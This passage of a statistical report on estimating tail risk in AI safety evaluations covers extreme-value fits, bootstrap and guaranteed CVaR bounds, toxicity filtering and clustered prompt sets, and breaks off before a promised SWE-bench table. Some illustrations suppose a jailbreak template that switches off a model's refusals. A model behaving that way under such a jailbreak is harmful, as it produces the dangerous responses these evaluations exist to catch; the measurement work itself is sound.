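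The uncertainty is large. If the testers fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With k = 30, the standard error is 0.26, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.1 to 0.9. Losses have an upper limit if ξ is −0.1, while 0.9 is close to the value of 1 at which CVaR becomes infinite. Including the errors in ξ, β and s, the standard error is about $94 for the 0.99 quantile and $670 for the 0.999 quantile. An interval based on the normal approximation would run from below zero to nearly $2,500 for the 0.999 quantile.

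The choice of threshold trades bias against variance. A low threshold includes more losses, but the curve may fit them badly. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a common model of market returns, has a tail index of 1/3. Pitera and Schmidt represent its tail with a threshold that 20% of values exceed and an index of only 0.212. The resulting 0.99 quantile is 4.61, close to the true value of 4.54, but the 0.9999 quantile is 17.4, well below the true value of 22.2. Extrapolating further into the tail increases the error and understates extreme losses.

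A higher threshold would reduce this bias of 0.12 in the index ξ. But in a sample of 300, moving from the worst 20% to the worst 5% leaves 15 values instead of 60, and the standard error of ξ rises from 0.16 to 0.34. At this sample size, the lower threshold gives a more accurate estimate of ξ despite its bias.

### Bootstrap intervals for a fitted tail

Statisticians long doubted whether the ordinary bootstrap, with resamples as large as the original sample, works for such fits. Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, proved that it does. Their estimator takes the k highest values, divides each by the next value below them, and takes logarithms. If H is the average of these logarithms and M the average of their squares, the estimated index is

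ξ = H + 1 − 1/(2(1 − H²/M))

The proof requires k to grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. It also requires the tail to approach the Pareto shape fast enough for the bias from the threshold to become negligible.

They tested the method by estimating the probability of exceeding a very high value, using samples of 200 and 1,000 from nine distributions that ranged from bounded ones to one with an infinite mean. They set the value so that the expected number of observations above it was 1, 0.5 or 0.25 in samples of 1,000, and 5, 1 or 0.5 in samples of 200. The percentile interval did better than the two other bootstrap intervals. Its coverage was better than that of the asymptotic interval for most distributions, especially those with light tails, and about equal for the rest.

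Litvinova and Silvapulle describe the bootstrap's coverage as reasonably close to the nominal 95% compared with other published simulations. That comparison does not establish that the interval is reliable enough for a safety claim. They also note that resampling fewer than n observations, the standard fix when bootstrapping a raw maximum, is valid in theory for these problems but doesn't seem to perform well in finite samples.

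Their practical example is a set of 2,156 Danish fire insurance claims, each above one million kroner. They estimated the probability of a claim above 300 million, which none of the claims reached. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound of 0.14% but no useful estimate. A curve fitted to the tail gives both an estimate and an interval, but this assumes that the curve continues beyond the data. The bootstrap and asymptotic intervals were close.

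To choose the threshold, they repeated the calculation for values of k from 20 to 300 and looked for a range in which the estimate hardly changed. It was stable from 45 to 105 claims, or about 2% to 5% of the data. In an evaluation set of 300 prompts, 2% to 5% is only 6 to 15 prompts, too few to show whether an estimate is stable.

De Haan and Zhou reached a matching result for another estimator, which uses weighted averages of the excesses themselves. In one simulation, they drew samples of 10,000 values from a distribution with ξ = 0.2 and fitted the highest 1,000. The errors of 100 bootstrap estimates had a similar distribution to those of estimates from 100 fresh samples, with no significant difference in a standard test (p = 0.58).

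The bootstrap failed when they divided the same data into blocks and used only the highest value in each. That estimate depends on which values share a block, and resampling reshuffles the blocks, which shifts all the bootstrap estimates by the same amount. Their spread around their own average still gives a usable standard error, so testers who group their prompts this way can use the bootstrap standard error but not the percentile interval.

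These proofs are compatible with the bootstrap's failure for the highest score. A fitted tail depends on k observations rather than on the maximum alone, and each has less influence as k grows. Each resample also produces a new fitted curve that extends beyond the data, so the fitted quantile can be higher than any observed score.

A fitted tail can avoid the problem of infinite variance if its estimator averages the logarithms of the values. Logarithms of heavy-tailed values are roughly exponentially distributed, so their variance is finite for any ξ. Litvinova and Silvapulle's estimator uses this approach and works even when the original values have an infinite mean. De Haan and Zhou's estimator averages the values without taking logarithms, and their result requires ξ to be below 1/2.

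Neither proof gives much reassurance at k = 15, where one extreme score can still change the fitted index substantially.

### Small-sample corrections

To test quantile estimates from small samples, Pitera and Schmidt simulated 100,000 losses from a generalised Pareto distribution, estimated the quantile from the previous 50 losses (42 in the most extreme case), and counted how often the next loss exceeded the estimate. All the simulated losses lie beyond the threshold, so if a fifth of observations exceed it, 50 losses correspond to a full sample of 250, which is slightly smaller than a typical safety benchmark.

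| Tail index | Intended rate | Quantile from sorted losses | Fitted quantile | Fitted quantile, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 5% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.39 | 7.5% | 9.1% | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| 1.19 | 10% | 11.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Without the correction, new losses exceeded the estimate too often in every case. In the first case, the fitted quantile averaged 4.57, only 1% below the true 4.61, so most of the excess comes from the estimate's variability. Larger losses are rarer, so an underestimate raises the exceedance rate more than an equally large overestimate lowers it.

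Their correction uses a bootstrap that draws from the fitted curve:

1. Fit the curve to the observed losses.
2. Simulate 50,000 samples of the same size from that curve and refit each one.
3. Find the multiplier for β that gives the intended exceedance rate in the simulations.
4. Apply the multiplier to the original fit, unless the original estimate is already unusually high.

The corrected quantile averages 4.83, about 5% above the true value. For CVaR, the uncorrected fit is close to the true value on average (6.73 against 6.70), but the corrected one is 14% too high at 7.66. The correction adds a safety margin for estimation error but doesn't provide a confidence interval, and testers should present it that way. The experiment was also favourable to the correction because the simulated losses followed the assumed curve exactly.

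### How often CVaR intervals contain the true value

Heinemann and Telg (2018), in *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall*, tested bootstrap intervals for CVaR on simulated market returns. The volatility of these returns changes over time, so the method first estimates the volatility and divides the returns by it, then computes the CVaR of the remaining shocks. The shocks were independent and had a moderately heavy tail (ξ = 1/6). The table gives results for the 90% percentile interval under one of two volatility models, with 2,000 simulations per sample size. Coverage under the other model differed by no more than about one percentage point.

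| Observations | Worst 5%: tail count | Coverage | Interval too low | Worst 1%: tail count | Coverage | Interval too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 85% | 12% | 5 | 71% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 89% | 9% | 10 | 81% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 90% | 6% | 50 | 87% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 90% | 6% | 100 | 88% | 8% |

A 90% interval should fall entirely below the true value in 5% of samples, but with five observations in the tail it did so in more than 25%. Coverage depends mainly on the number of observations in the tail. With 50, it was 89% in samples of 1,000 and 87% in samples of 5,000. CVaR at 0.95 from 300 prompts uses 15 tail observations, so if the tail is similar, its 90% interval would probably contain the true value a little over 80% of the time. Some of the shortfall in coverage in these simulations comes from estimating volatility, which isn't necessary for independent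 prompts.

The two other bootstrap intervals that Heinemann and Telg tried were no better overall. The choice of interval matters more for quantiles. Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2020), in *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found that the percentile interval, which they call "reversed-tails", had accurate coverage, but that reflecting it around the estimate gave coverage below the nominal level.

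The entire percentile interval is too low whenever the highest observed score is below the true CVaR, because no resampled CVaR can exceed that score. In a generalised Pareto tail, the share of the worst prompts that score above their own average is (1 − ξ)^(1/ξ). This share is 37% when ξ is close to 0 but 25% when ξ is 0.5, because a few very large values pull the average up. The table gives the chance that none of 300 independent scores reaches the true CVaR, which is a minimum failure rate for the interval.

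| Tail index | CVaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 79% |

A 95% interval should be too low in only 2.5% of samples. For CVaR at 0.99, 300 prompts are far too few to achieve this, even with a light tail. For CVaR at 0.95 with ξ = 0.5, the interval is too low in nearly 2.5% of samples just because the highest score is below the true CVaR. The actual failure rates are higher, since an interval can also be too low when the highest score is above the true CVaR. By the same reasoning, the failure rate for the worst 1% should be at least about 18% in Heinemann and Telg's smallest sample, and they observed 28%.

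Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, report that their large-sample variance formula for independent losses works well in finite samples. In a later summary, they caution that no formula is guaranteed to work in all circumstances and recommend checking theirs for each application. Actuaries can do this easily because they often simulate losses from a model and can generate as many as they need. Testers with 300 scores would have to simulate from a fitted distribution, and the reliability of the check would depend on how well that distribution fits.

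Kaiser and Brazauskas (2006), in *Interval Estimation of Actuarial Risk Measures*, compared 95% intervals in samples of 25, 50, 100 and 250 independent losses. They drew the losses from Pareto, lognormal and exponential distributions with the same CVaR at 0.95 (2.107) and shapes so similar that ordinary checks would probably not distinguish them. They generated 5,000 samples for each setting and repeated the experiment five times. In a second version, each loss had a 5% chance of being an outlier between 10 and 50. They concluded that intervals combining approximate knowledge of the distribution with an estimator insensitive to outliers performed satisfactorily in both versions.

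This advice could be dangerous in a safety evaluation. Kaiser and Brazauskas treat the outliers as contamination and try to estimate the CVaR of the clean distribution. If the outliers are genuine, they make up almost all of the worst 5%, and the true CVaR is about 30 instead of 2.1. An evaluation's outliers may be the dangerous responses it was meant to find, so testers should discount them only after establishing that they are errors, such as a judge's misreading.

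### When AI scores are heavy-tailed

A harm score between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 100, cannot have a heavy tail, so the normal approximation works once the sample is large enough. For the fifteen highest scores of the fictional evaluation with 300 prompts, Litvinova and Silvapulle's formula gives H = 0.244, M = 0.089 and an index of −0.27, which correctly indicates an upper limit. But the 95% interval for the index runs from about −0.8 to 0.3, so these scores alone cannot rule out a heavy tail. The fitted 0.999 quantile is 102, which is above the highest possible score.

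SHARP's logarithmic transformation nearly removes the upper limit on harm scores, but the transformed scores don't necessarily have a heavy tail. If harm scores are spread evenly near their maximum of 1, the transformed scores have an exponential tail, with an index of 0. The index is positive only if harm scores are concentrated much more strongly near 1.

Run time can have a heavy tail when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent retries each task until it succeeds, and its chance of success per attempt is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across tasks. The share of tasks that need more than t attempts is then 1/(t + 1). This distribution has a tail index of 1, so the average number of attempts is infinite, and a few nearly impossible tasks account for most of the total. Money lost by an agent can behave similarly if larger mistakes are possible at every scale. A time limit or spending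 cap makes the variance finite, but a cap far above the observed values makes little difference to a small sample.

Bounded scores can cause the same problem in a small sample if large values are rare. Suppose one prompt in 200 gets a harm score of 1 and the rest of the worst 5% all score 0.1. The true CVaR at 0.95 is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In 22% of samples of 300, no prompt scores 1. The estimated CVaR and the upper end of its bootstrap interval are then at most 0.1, below the true value. A percentile interval fails about this often when the tail index is between 0.75 and 0.9. With 3,000 prompts, the chance that none scores 1 is less than one in a million, but a truly heavy tail would still cause errors.

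Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution would not help in those 22% of samples. The method assumes that moderate scores indicate how extreme ones behave. This may be true of small and large fires, but if a model's worst responses come from a separate weakness, such as a jailbreak that disables its refusals, the ordinary scores contain no information about them.

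## Guaranteed bounds on a model's toxicity tail

When scores have an upper limit, testers can allow for bad responses missing from their sample by assuming that these would get the highest possible score. Some interval methods use this assumption to guarantee coverage for any sample size and score distribution, just as Clopper-Pearson guarantees it for pass-or-fail results. Researchers have tried several of these methods on toxicity (insulting, threatening or hateful language), which is a convenient test case because classifiers such as the openly available Detoxify can score any response between 0 and 1.

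### How a confidence band becomes a bound

For every score x, a sample shows what share of prompts scored x or less. A confidence band sets a margin on all of these shares at once. The best-known band comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With 95% probability, no observed share exceeds the true share by more than

margin = √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n))

For 300 prompts the margin is 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points.

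To get an upper bound, the testers construct the worst distribution that the band allows by replacing the lowest 7.1% of the scores with the highest possible score, then recompute the metric. The altered sample gives upper bounds on the mean, every quantile and CVaR. These bounds all hold simultaneously with 95% probability, and *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) points out that testers do not have to divide the 5% error allowance among them. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same step in the other direction, for a lower bound on average performance.

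In the fictional evaluation, the band replaces about 21 of the 300 scores with 100. The bound on the mean is at most 27.1, compared with 21.7 from the normal approximation. The bound on the 0.9 quantile is 64, whereas the exact rank method for a single quantile gives at most 54. The bound on CVaR at 0.95 is 100, which is uninformative, because the worst 5% of 300 prompts is 15 prompts and at least 21 now score 100. It would be 100 even if every response had scored 0. The margin falls to 5% only at 600 prompts, so the bound is informative only for larger samples.

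Thomas and Learned-Miller published an explicit formula for such CVaR bounds in 2019, and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows that the formula is equivalent to using the DKW band. According to *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), the formula is very sharp in practice but depends suboptimally on the tail share. Halving the tail from 5% to 2.5% doubles the share of the tail that testers must count at the maximum score.

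An earlier inequality, which Brown proved in 2007, scales better. It adds a margin to the estimated CVaR, as a fraction of the scale, of

√(5 ln(3/0.05) / (tail share × n))

Halving the tail share increases this margin by only 41%, but the constants are so large that with 300 prompts the margin is 117 points on a 100-point scale. With 3,000 prompts and scores in the same proportions as in the fictional data, Brown's bound is 107 and Thomas and Learned-Miller's is 88.

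### Berk-Jones bands

The DKW margin is the same at every score, which makes it larger than necessary near the top. In 99.8% of samples of 300, fewer than 2% of the population's prompts score above the highest observed score, yet the DKW margin is 7.1%. A Berk-Jones band gives each rank its own margin, set so that each margin has the same low chance of being too small and the chance that any of them is too small is 5%. For the highest of 300 scores, the margin is about 2%. The resulting bound on the fictional CVaR is about 93, so 300 prompts now give a little information.

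Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) brought these bands into machine learning in *Quantile Risk Control*. They also introduced a truncated version that ignores the lower ranks, which allows tighter margins in the tail. In one experiment, they used 500 photographs to choose among 500 settings of an object-recognition system and bounded its CVaR at 0.9 on a loss scale from 0 to 1.

| Band | Guaranteed CVaR | CVaR on other photographs |
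|---|---|---|
| Constant margin (as in DKW) | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The bounds had to hold for all 500 settings at once, so each band could have at most a 0.01% chance of failing. This raised the constant margin from 5.5 percentage points, the value for a single setting fixed in advance, to 9.6 points, which is nearly the whole 10% tail. Even the best bound was twice the actual CVaR.

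A band is also wider than necessary for bounding any single metric. When Snell and colleagues fixed a single setting and bounded an average of quantiles on two other tasks, the truncated bands failed in 2.6% to 4.3% of 1,000 trials, close to the permitted 5%. But the bounds on the average calculated from those bands failed in at most 0.5%.

### A bound with a preset cut-off

Testers who need only one metric can avoid the band. In 2005 Gaffke proposed a bound for the mean of scores on a limited scale, and Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that its coverage is never below the nominal level. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, gives a quick way to calculate it. The idea is similar to the bootstrap:

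1. Add one imaginary prompt with the highest possible score.
2. Give all the scores random weights that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely, and compute the weighted mean.
3. Find the value that this weighted mean stays below 95% of the time.

For pass-or-fail results, this is the Clopper-Pearson bound. It gives about 22 for the mean of the fictional evaluation, close to the 21.7 from the normal approximation.

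Abraham covers only means, but the method can be extended to CVaR with the minimisation formula. CVaR is the formula's lowest value over all cut-offs, so the value at any single cut-off c is at least the CVaR. If the testers fix c before they see the scores, they can put Gaffke's bound on the mean excess into the formula and get a guaranteed upper bound on CVaR.

Suppose the cut-off is 55, chosen because it was the 0.95 quantile of an earlier model. The upper bound on the mean excess is 1.42 points, so the bound on CVaR is 55 + 1.42/0.05 = 83.5. A cut-off of 60 would give about 82, so the choice matters little here. A poor choice makes the bound looser but not invalid, though the guarantee holds only if the cut-off is chosen before looking at the results.

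The table compares 95% upper bounds on CVaR at 0.95. Larger samples are assumed to have scores in the same proportions as the fictional sample, so the CVaR estimate is always 70.

| Prompts | DKW margin | DKW bound | Gaffke bound, cut-off 55 | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.1% | 100 | 83.5 | 78.2 |
| 600 | 5.0% | 100 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| 1,200 | 3.5% | 96 | 75.3 | 74.1 |
| 3,000 | 2.2% | 88 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
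| 10,000 | 1.2% | 81 | 71.5 | 71.4 |

In the earlier example, one prompt in 200 scores 1 and the true CVaR is 0.19. When a sample of 300 contains no score of 1, the upper end of the bootstrap interval is below the true CVaR, but the Gaffke bound with a preset cut-off of 0.1 is 0.28, which is above it.

### How low a guaranteed bound can go

Sample size limits how tight a guaranteed bound can be, whatever the method. Suppose all 300 responses score 0. A population in which just under 0.99% of prompts score 100 and the rest score 0 would produce such a sample more than 5% of the time. Those prompts make up about a fifth of the worst 5%, so the population's CVaR, the mean score of that 5%, is about 19.9. Any method that guarantees 95% coverage must therefore report an upper bound of at least about 19.9 even when every sampled response scores 0.

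This minimum is about 60/n of the scale, so testers need 6,000 prompts to bring it down to 1% of the scale. Guaranteed bounds are also very loose when the scale ends far above nearly all real scores. SHARP's log-risk score can reach 55.3 (13.8 on each of four dimensions), almost entirely because of the small constant inside its logarithm. With 901 prompts, a guaranteed bound on CVaR would be at least 3.7 even for a model with perfect scores. By comparison, SHARP's bootstrap interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends at 2.00.

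### Choosing a system prompt by its toxic tail

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used Berk-Jones bands to choose a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. They wanted a prompt that made the model helpful and for which, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of responses would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. They tested 20 candidate prompts on 3,500 user queries with Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, and scored toxicity with Detoxify.

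The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit on new queries, but the most helpful prompt that passed the check stayed within it.

Guaranteeing a quantile takes much less data than guaranteeing a CVaR. For a single system prompt, the exact rank method would allow up to 236 of the 3,500 responses (6.7%) to score above 0.05. With 300 queries, it would allow 14 (4.7%). But the quantile requirement doesn't limit how toxic the worst 7.5% of responses are.

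The guarantee also holds only for queries like those in the sample. Zollo and colleagues tested this with a set of deliberately harmful queries. The bound on median toxicity computed from ordinary queries was 0.00078, slightly below the harmful queries' actual median of 0.00083, so the bound failed. They then reweighted the ordinary queries to resemble the harmful ones and allowed for uncertainty in the weights. The new bound of 0.0154 was valid but about 19 times the actual value. They had 40,000 scored queries and were bounding only the median. A bound on the tail would be harder to obtain.

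### Filtering responses to control CVaR

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, control the average toxicity of the worst responses by filtering what the model produces. Their method assumes that human ratings are the truth but too expensive to collect in everyday use, so a cheap automatic scorer does the filtering. It works as follows:

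1. Generate several responses to each calibration prompt and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible threshold, keep the responses that the automatic scorer places below it, and record the worst human rating among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings. Choose the loosest threshold for which this bound, and the bound for every stricter threshold, is within the target.
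4. In use, generate responses until one scores below the threshold.

A conservative bound makes the threshold stricter than necessary, so the model has to generate more responses before one passes.

The team used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic continuations. Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each prompt. Detoxify scores replaced human ratings, and a deliberately biased version of Detoxify was the automatic scorer. The team used 6,000 of the prompts to set the threshold and the other 4,000 to test it, with CVaR targets from 0.15 to 0.35.

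The paper compares a DKW bound, a Berk-Jones bound and its own bound, which adds a normal-approximation margin to the estimated CVaR. All three kept average CVaR on the test prompts below the target. The paper's bound came closest to the target and needed the fewest responses. Its advantage grew as the tail narrowed from the worst half of prompts to the worst tenth.

Much of this pattern follows from the DKW formula. Chen and colleagues use a two-sided version with a margin of 1.75 percentage points for 6,000 prompts. That margin is 3.5% of the worst half but 17.5% of the worst tenth. If the scale ends at 1, the DKW bound on CVaR at 0.9 is at least 0.175 even when every response scores 0, so it cannot meet the strictest target of 0.15. The lowest bound that any guaranteed method could give with 6,000 prompts is only 0.005.

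The theorem for the paper's preferred method is asymptotic, although the introduction describes the guarantees as finite-sample. Only the DKW and Berk-Jones versions have guaranteed coverage at a given sample size. The experiment cannot establish whether the preferred method reaches 95% coverage in practice, because the team repeated it only 15 times, on different splits of the same prompts. Even in 15 independent trials, a method with 85% coverage would have a 9% chance of never failing.

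### A test with 200 calibration examples

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check of coverage with less data. It used 200 calibration examples, 500 test examples and 1,000 repetitions on each of three tasks: outlining polyps in medical images, recognising objects in photographs and labelling emotions in online comments. The loss was the share of correct labels or pixels that the system missed. The target for CVaR at 0.8 was 0.4, with 90% confidence.

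| Method | Guarantee | Share of trials within the target | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Berk-Jones | Any sample size | 100% | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| Normal approximation (Chen and colleagues) | Large samples only | 84% | Not reported |
| New method (Shi and colleagues) | Stated for any sample size | 92.5% to 95.9% | 0.08 to 0.14 |

The Berk-Jones bound was so conservative that the actual CVaR averaged about 0.07 instead of 0.4. On the emotion task, the system had to offer an average of 11 of the 28 possible labels per comment with this bound, compared with 5 under the new method.

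Shi and colleagues conclude that the normal approximation is invalid for small samples, but most of its shortfall comes from how they measured coverage. They counted a success when the CVaR of the 500 test examples was within the target. The method is meant to bound the CVaR of the whole population, and a test set of 500 has sampling error of its own. A perfect 90% bound on the population's CVaR would pass this check in only about 86% of trials:

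1.28 / √(1 + 200/500) = 1.08 standard errors, which corresponds to 86%

The observed 84% is therefore only about two percentage points too low. The tail contained 40 calibration examples, and Heinemann and Telg's simulations showed that the approximation can be much worse with fewer.

The new method, designed for this kind of check, estimates how the losses from a future test set of known size will be distributed among the calibration losses, and assigns each future loss the highest value in its interval. Its proof assumes, but does not show, that a certain ranking is uniformly random even though the ranking depends on the calibration losses, so the measured coverage is better evidence for the method than the stated guarantee.

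### Scores without an upper limit

All of these guarantees for CVaR require an upper bound on the score. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that, without some such restriction, no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution.

Suppose testers let an AI agent make 300 purchases and want an upper bound on its mean loss. A second agent behaves identically except that one purchase in 30,000 loses $3 million. Its mean loss is about $100 higher, but 99% of samples of 300 contain no such purchase and look like samples from the first agent. A bound with 95% coverage for the second agent must therefore be at least $100 above the first agent's mean in at least 94% of the first agent's samples. The same argument works for any larger loss, so the bound would have to be infinite in at least 94% of those samples.

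CVaR has the same problem because it is also a mean. Quantiles do not, because a loss that occurs once in 30,000 purchases hardly moves the 0.95 quantile, however large the loss is. This is why *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) needs a restrictive assumption about the tail to bound CVaR but not to bound quantiles.

A spending cap makes a guaranteed bound possible, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. With a cap of $3 million per purchase and no losses in 300 purchases, the 95% upper bound on the mean loss is still about $29,800. If testers set a realistic cap and enforce it when the agent is in use, the bound is tighter and the agent is safer.

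### Width against coverage

Abraham measured how much wider intervals for a mean become when their coverage is guaranteed, using scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 and samples of 30. Across 3,321 possible distributions, the coverage of the normal 95% interval fell as low as 31%, while Gaffke's never fell below 95.4%. Gaffke's interval was only 13% wider on average than the normal one, while intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, an older guaranteed method, were twice as wide as the normal ones.

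For CVaR, the Gaffke bound is looser than the normal bound, and the gap is larger in small samples. In the fictional evaluation, the normal upper bound is 8 points above the estimate and the Gaffke bound is 13 or 14 points above it. At 1,200 prompts the two bounds differ by about one point. The Gaffke bound is still the better choice for a developer who must keep CVaR below a limit, because the normal bound is most likely to be too low when the sample happens to contain few bad prompts. A DKW bound would be a poor choice for this decision, because with 300 prompts the developer would reject every model, however safe.

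For exploratory work, such as deciding which of several models to examine further, the normal interval is usually good enough if the tail count is at least 50 or so. If the count is lower, or the top of the scale is arbitrary, an exact bound on a quantile or a failure rate is more useful than any interval for CVaR.

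## Prompts that share a source: GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench

Even a bound that holds for every sample size and score distribution requires independent prompts, and many evaluation sets don't have them. Writing 300 unrelated prompts is slow, so testers often write 30 templates and fill in each one ten ways. If a model fails on one version of a template, it will probably fail on several others. Statisticians call such a group of related prompts a cluster. The 300 responses then contain less information than responses to 300 unrelated prompts would, and the ordinary error bar, which assumes independence, is too short.

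### The design effect

Suppose every score has variance σ², and any two scores from the same template have correlation ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, the template makes no difference. If ρ is 1, all versions of a template get the same score. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A template with m prompts has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

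variance of the template's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in square brackets is called the design effect in survey sampling. If the templates are independent and equally large, the same factor multiplies the variance of the mean over the whole set. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would estimate the mean equally well.

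With ten prompts per template and an assumed ρ of 0.3,

design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

effective sample size = 300 / 3.7 = 81

In the fictional evaluation, the standard error of the mean rises by a factor of √3.7, from 1.04 to 2.0, and the 95% interval widens from 18.0–22.0 to 16.1–23.9. Intervals computed the ordinary way would contain the true mean only about 69% of the time. With an effective sample size of 81 prompts, the worst 5% is about 4 prompts instead of 15.

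Adding more versions of the same templates hardly raises the effective sample size, which can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, or 30 / 0.3 = 100 here. Adding templates helps more. Sixty templates with five versions each also make 300 prompts, but their effective sample size is 136.

### Correlation in the tail

The estimate of 4 prompts assumes that ρ is the same for the tail as for the mean, which may be wrong. For a tail share, the relevant ρ measures how strongly prompts from one template tend to land in the tail together. Suppose one template in ten contains a jailbreak that puts half of its versions among the worst 5% of all prompts. The other templates never produce such a response, and templates make no other difference to the scores. The correlation is the variance of the templates' tail rates divided by the variance of a single yes-or-no result:

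ρ for the tail = (0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.47

In the fictional evaluation, the worst 5% of responses average 70 and the rest average 17.4, so the correlation between the scores themselves is only 0.19. The 300 prompts then give about as much information as 110 independent prompts for estimating the mean, but only 57 for estimating the tail share, and the worst 5% of 57 is about three prompts. The mean can instead have the smaller effective sample size if templates differ widely in their typical scores but the extreme scores come from random lapses that could affect any prompt.

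Clustering also makes a run with no failures weaker evidence of a low failure rate. If all versions of a template pass or fail together, 300 passes from 30 templates count as only 30 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. Testers can make the guaranteed bounds valid again by treating each template's average as one observation, but 30 observations can be too few for a useful bound. With a preset cut-off of 55, the Gaffke bound on CVaR at 0.95 would be above 100, the top of the scale, even if no response scored more than 55.

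### 100 problems from 100 templates or from 10

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of clustering in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. The benchmark has many versions of each of its 250 templates, which its creators derived from 100 original questions at up to three levels of difficulty. Qiu used 20 versions per template and had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt every problem 64 times.

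Qiu used these answers to simulate evaluations that differed only in the number of templates. Each had 100 problems, the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem. For each number of templates, Qiu drew 1,000 evaluations and checked how often their 95% intervals contained the model's score on the whole pool. The coverage figures are for the average success rate per attempt.

| Templates × versions | Standard deviation, success per attempt | Standard deviation, success within 16 attempts | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
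|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 2.3 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 3.9 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than triples. With ten templates, a difference of 10 points between two models can easily be noise.

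The correlation between versions of a template was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten versions is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7. By this formula, 100 problems from ten templates give about as much precision as 13 independent problems. Moving from five to ten versions per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The formula predicts that the standard deviation will rise by a factor of √7.7 = 2.8 when the problems come from 10 templates instead of 100. Qiu tested such predictions by estimating ρ from 15 of the original questions and measuring the spread on the other 85. The measured factor was larger, 3.5, because the evaluations with 100 templates used much of the pool, including 30 of the 40 templates at the hardest level. A sample that contains most of a list closely resembles the whole list, so its score varies unusually little. This also explains why the ordinary interval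 has 99% coverage in the first row.

Survey statisticians allow for this with a finite-population correction. If a sample contains t of the T available templates, they multiply the variance due to differences between templates by 1 − t/T. With the correction, the predicted factor was 3.49, compared with a measured 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and predictions from a single division had errors ranging from −13% to +16%.

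The correction is appropriate for estimating a score on a fixed list of templates. But a safety claim usually concerns attacks that nobody has written yet, so the list has no fixed length and the correction doesn't apply. Qiu therefore recommends widening the ordinary interval by 2.8, not 3.5, when ten templates come from a larger pool.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

Testers can also estimate the effect of clustering from the evaluation's own results. Miller recommends this for language-model tests whenever questions share a source, such as several questions about one reading passage. The calculation of a clustered standard error has three steps:

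1. Subtract the overall mean from every score.
2. Add up these differences within each template.
3. Square the totals, add the squares together, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

If the scores within a template tend to be high or low together, the differences in step 2 add up instead of cancelling out. In the fictional evaluation, 3 of the 300 responses are failures, and the ordinary standard error of the failure rate is 0.57%. The clustered standard error is 0.55% if the failures come from three different templates and 0.98% if they all come from the same one.

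The cluster bootstrap applies the same idea by drawing whole templates with replacement, keeping all the prompts in each, and recomputing the metric. It is attractive for tail metrics because it needs no new formula for CVaR or a quantile. On GSM-Symbolic it did much better than the ordinary interval, but its coverage still fell to 85% with ten templates.

Both methods become unreliable when there are few clusters, because they estimate the variance between templates from only the templates in the sample. As with individual scores, resampling T templates shrinks this variance by a factor of (T − 1)/T. The ten GSM-Symbolic templates came from three difficulty levels, with four from one level and three from each of the others, and resampling within a group of three loses a third of the variance. The estimate is also erratic, since three or four templates may happen to be very similar.

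Qiu's other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is a more extreme case. It has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu took the public results of 129 systems and simulated evaluations with 40 tasks each. The table gives the coverage of the cluster bootstrap's 95% interval.

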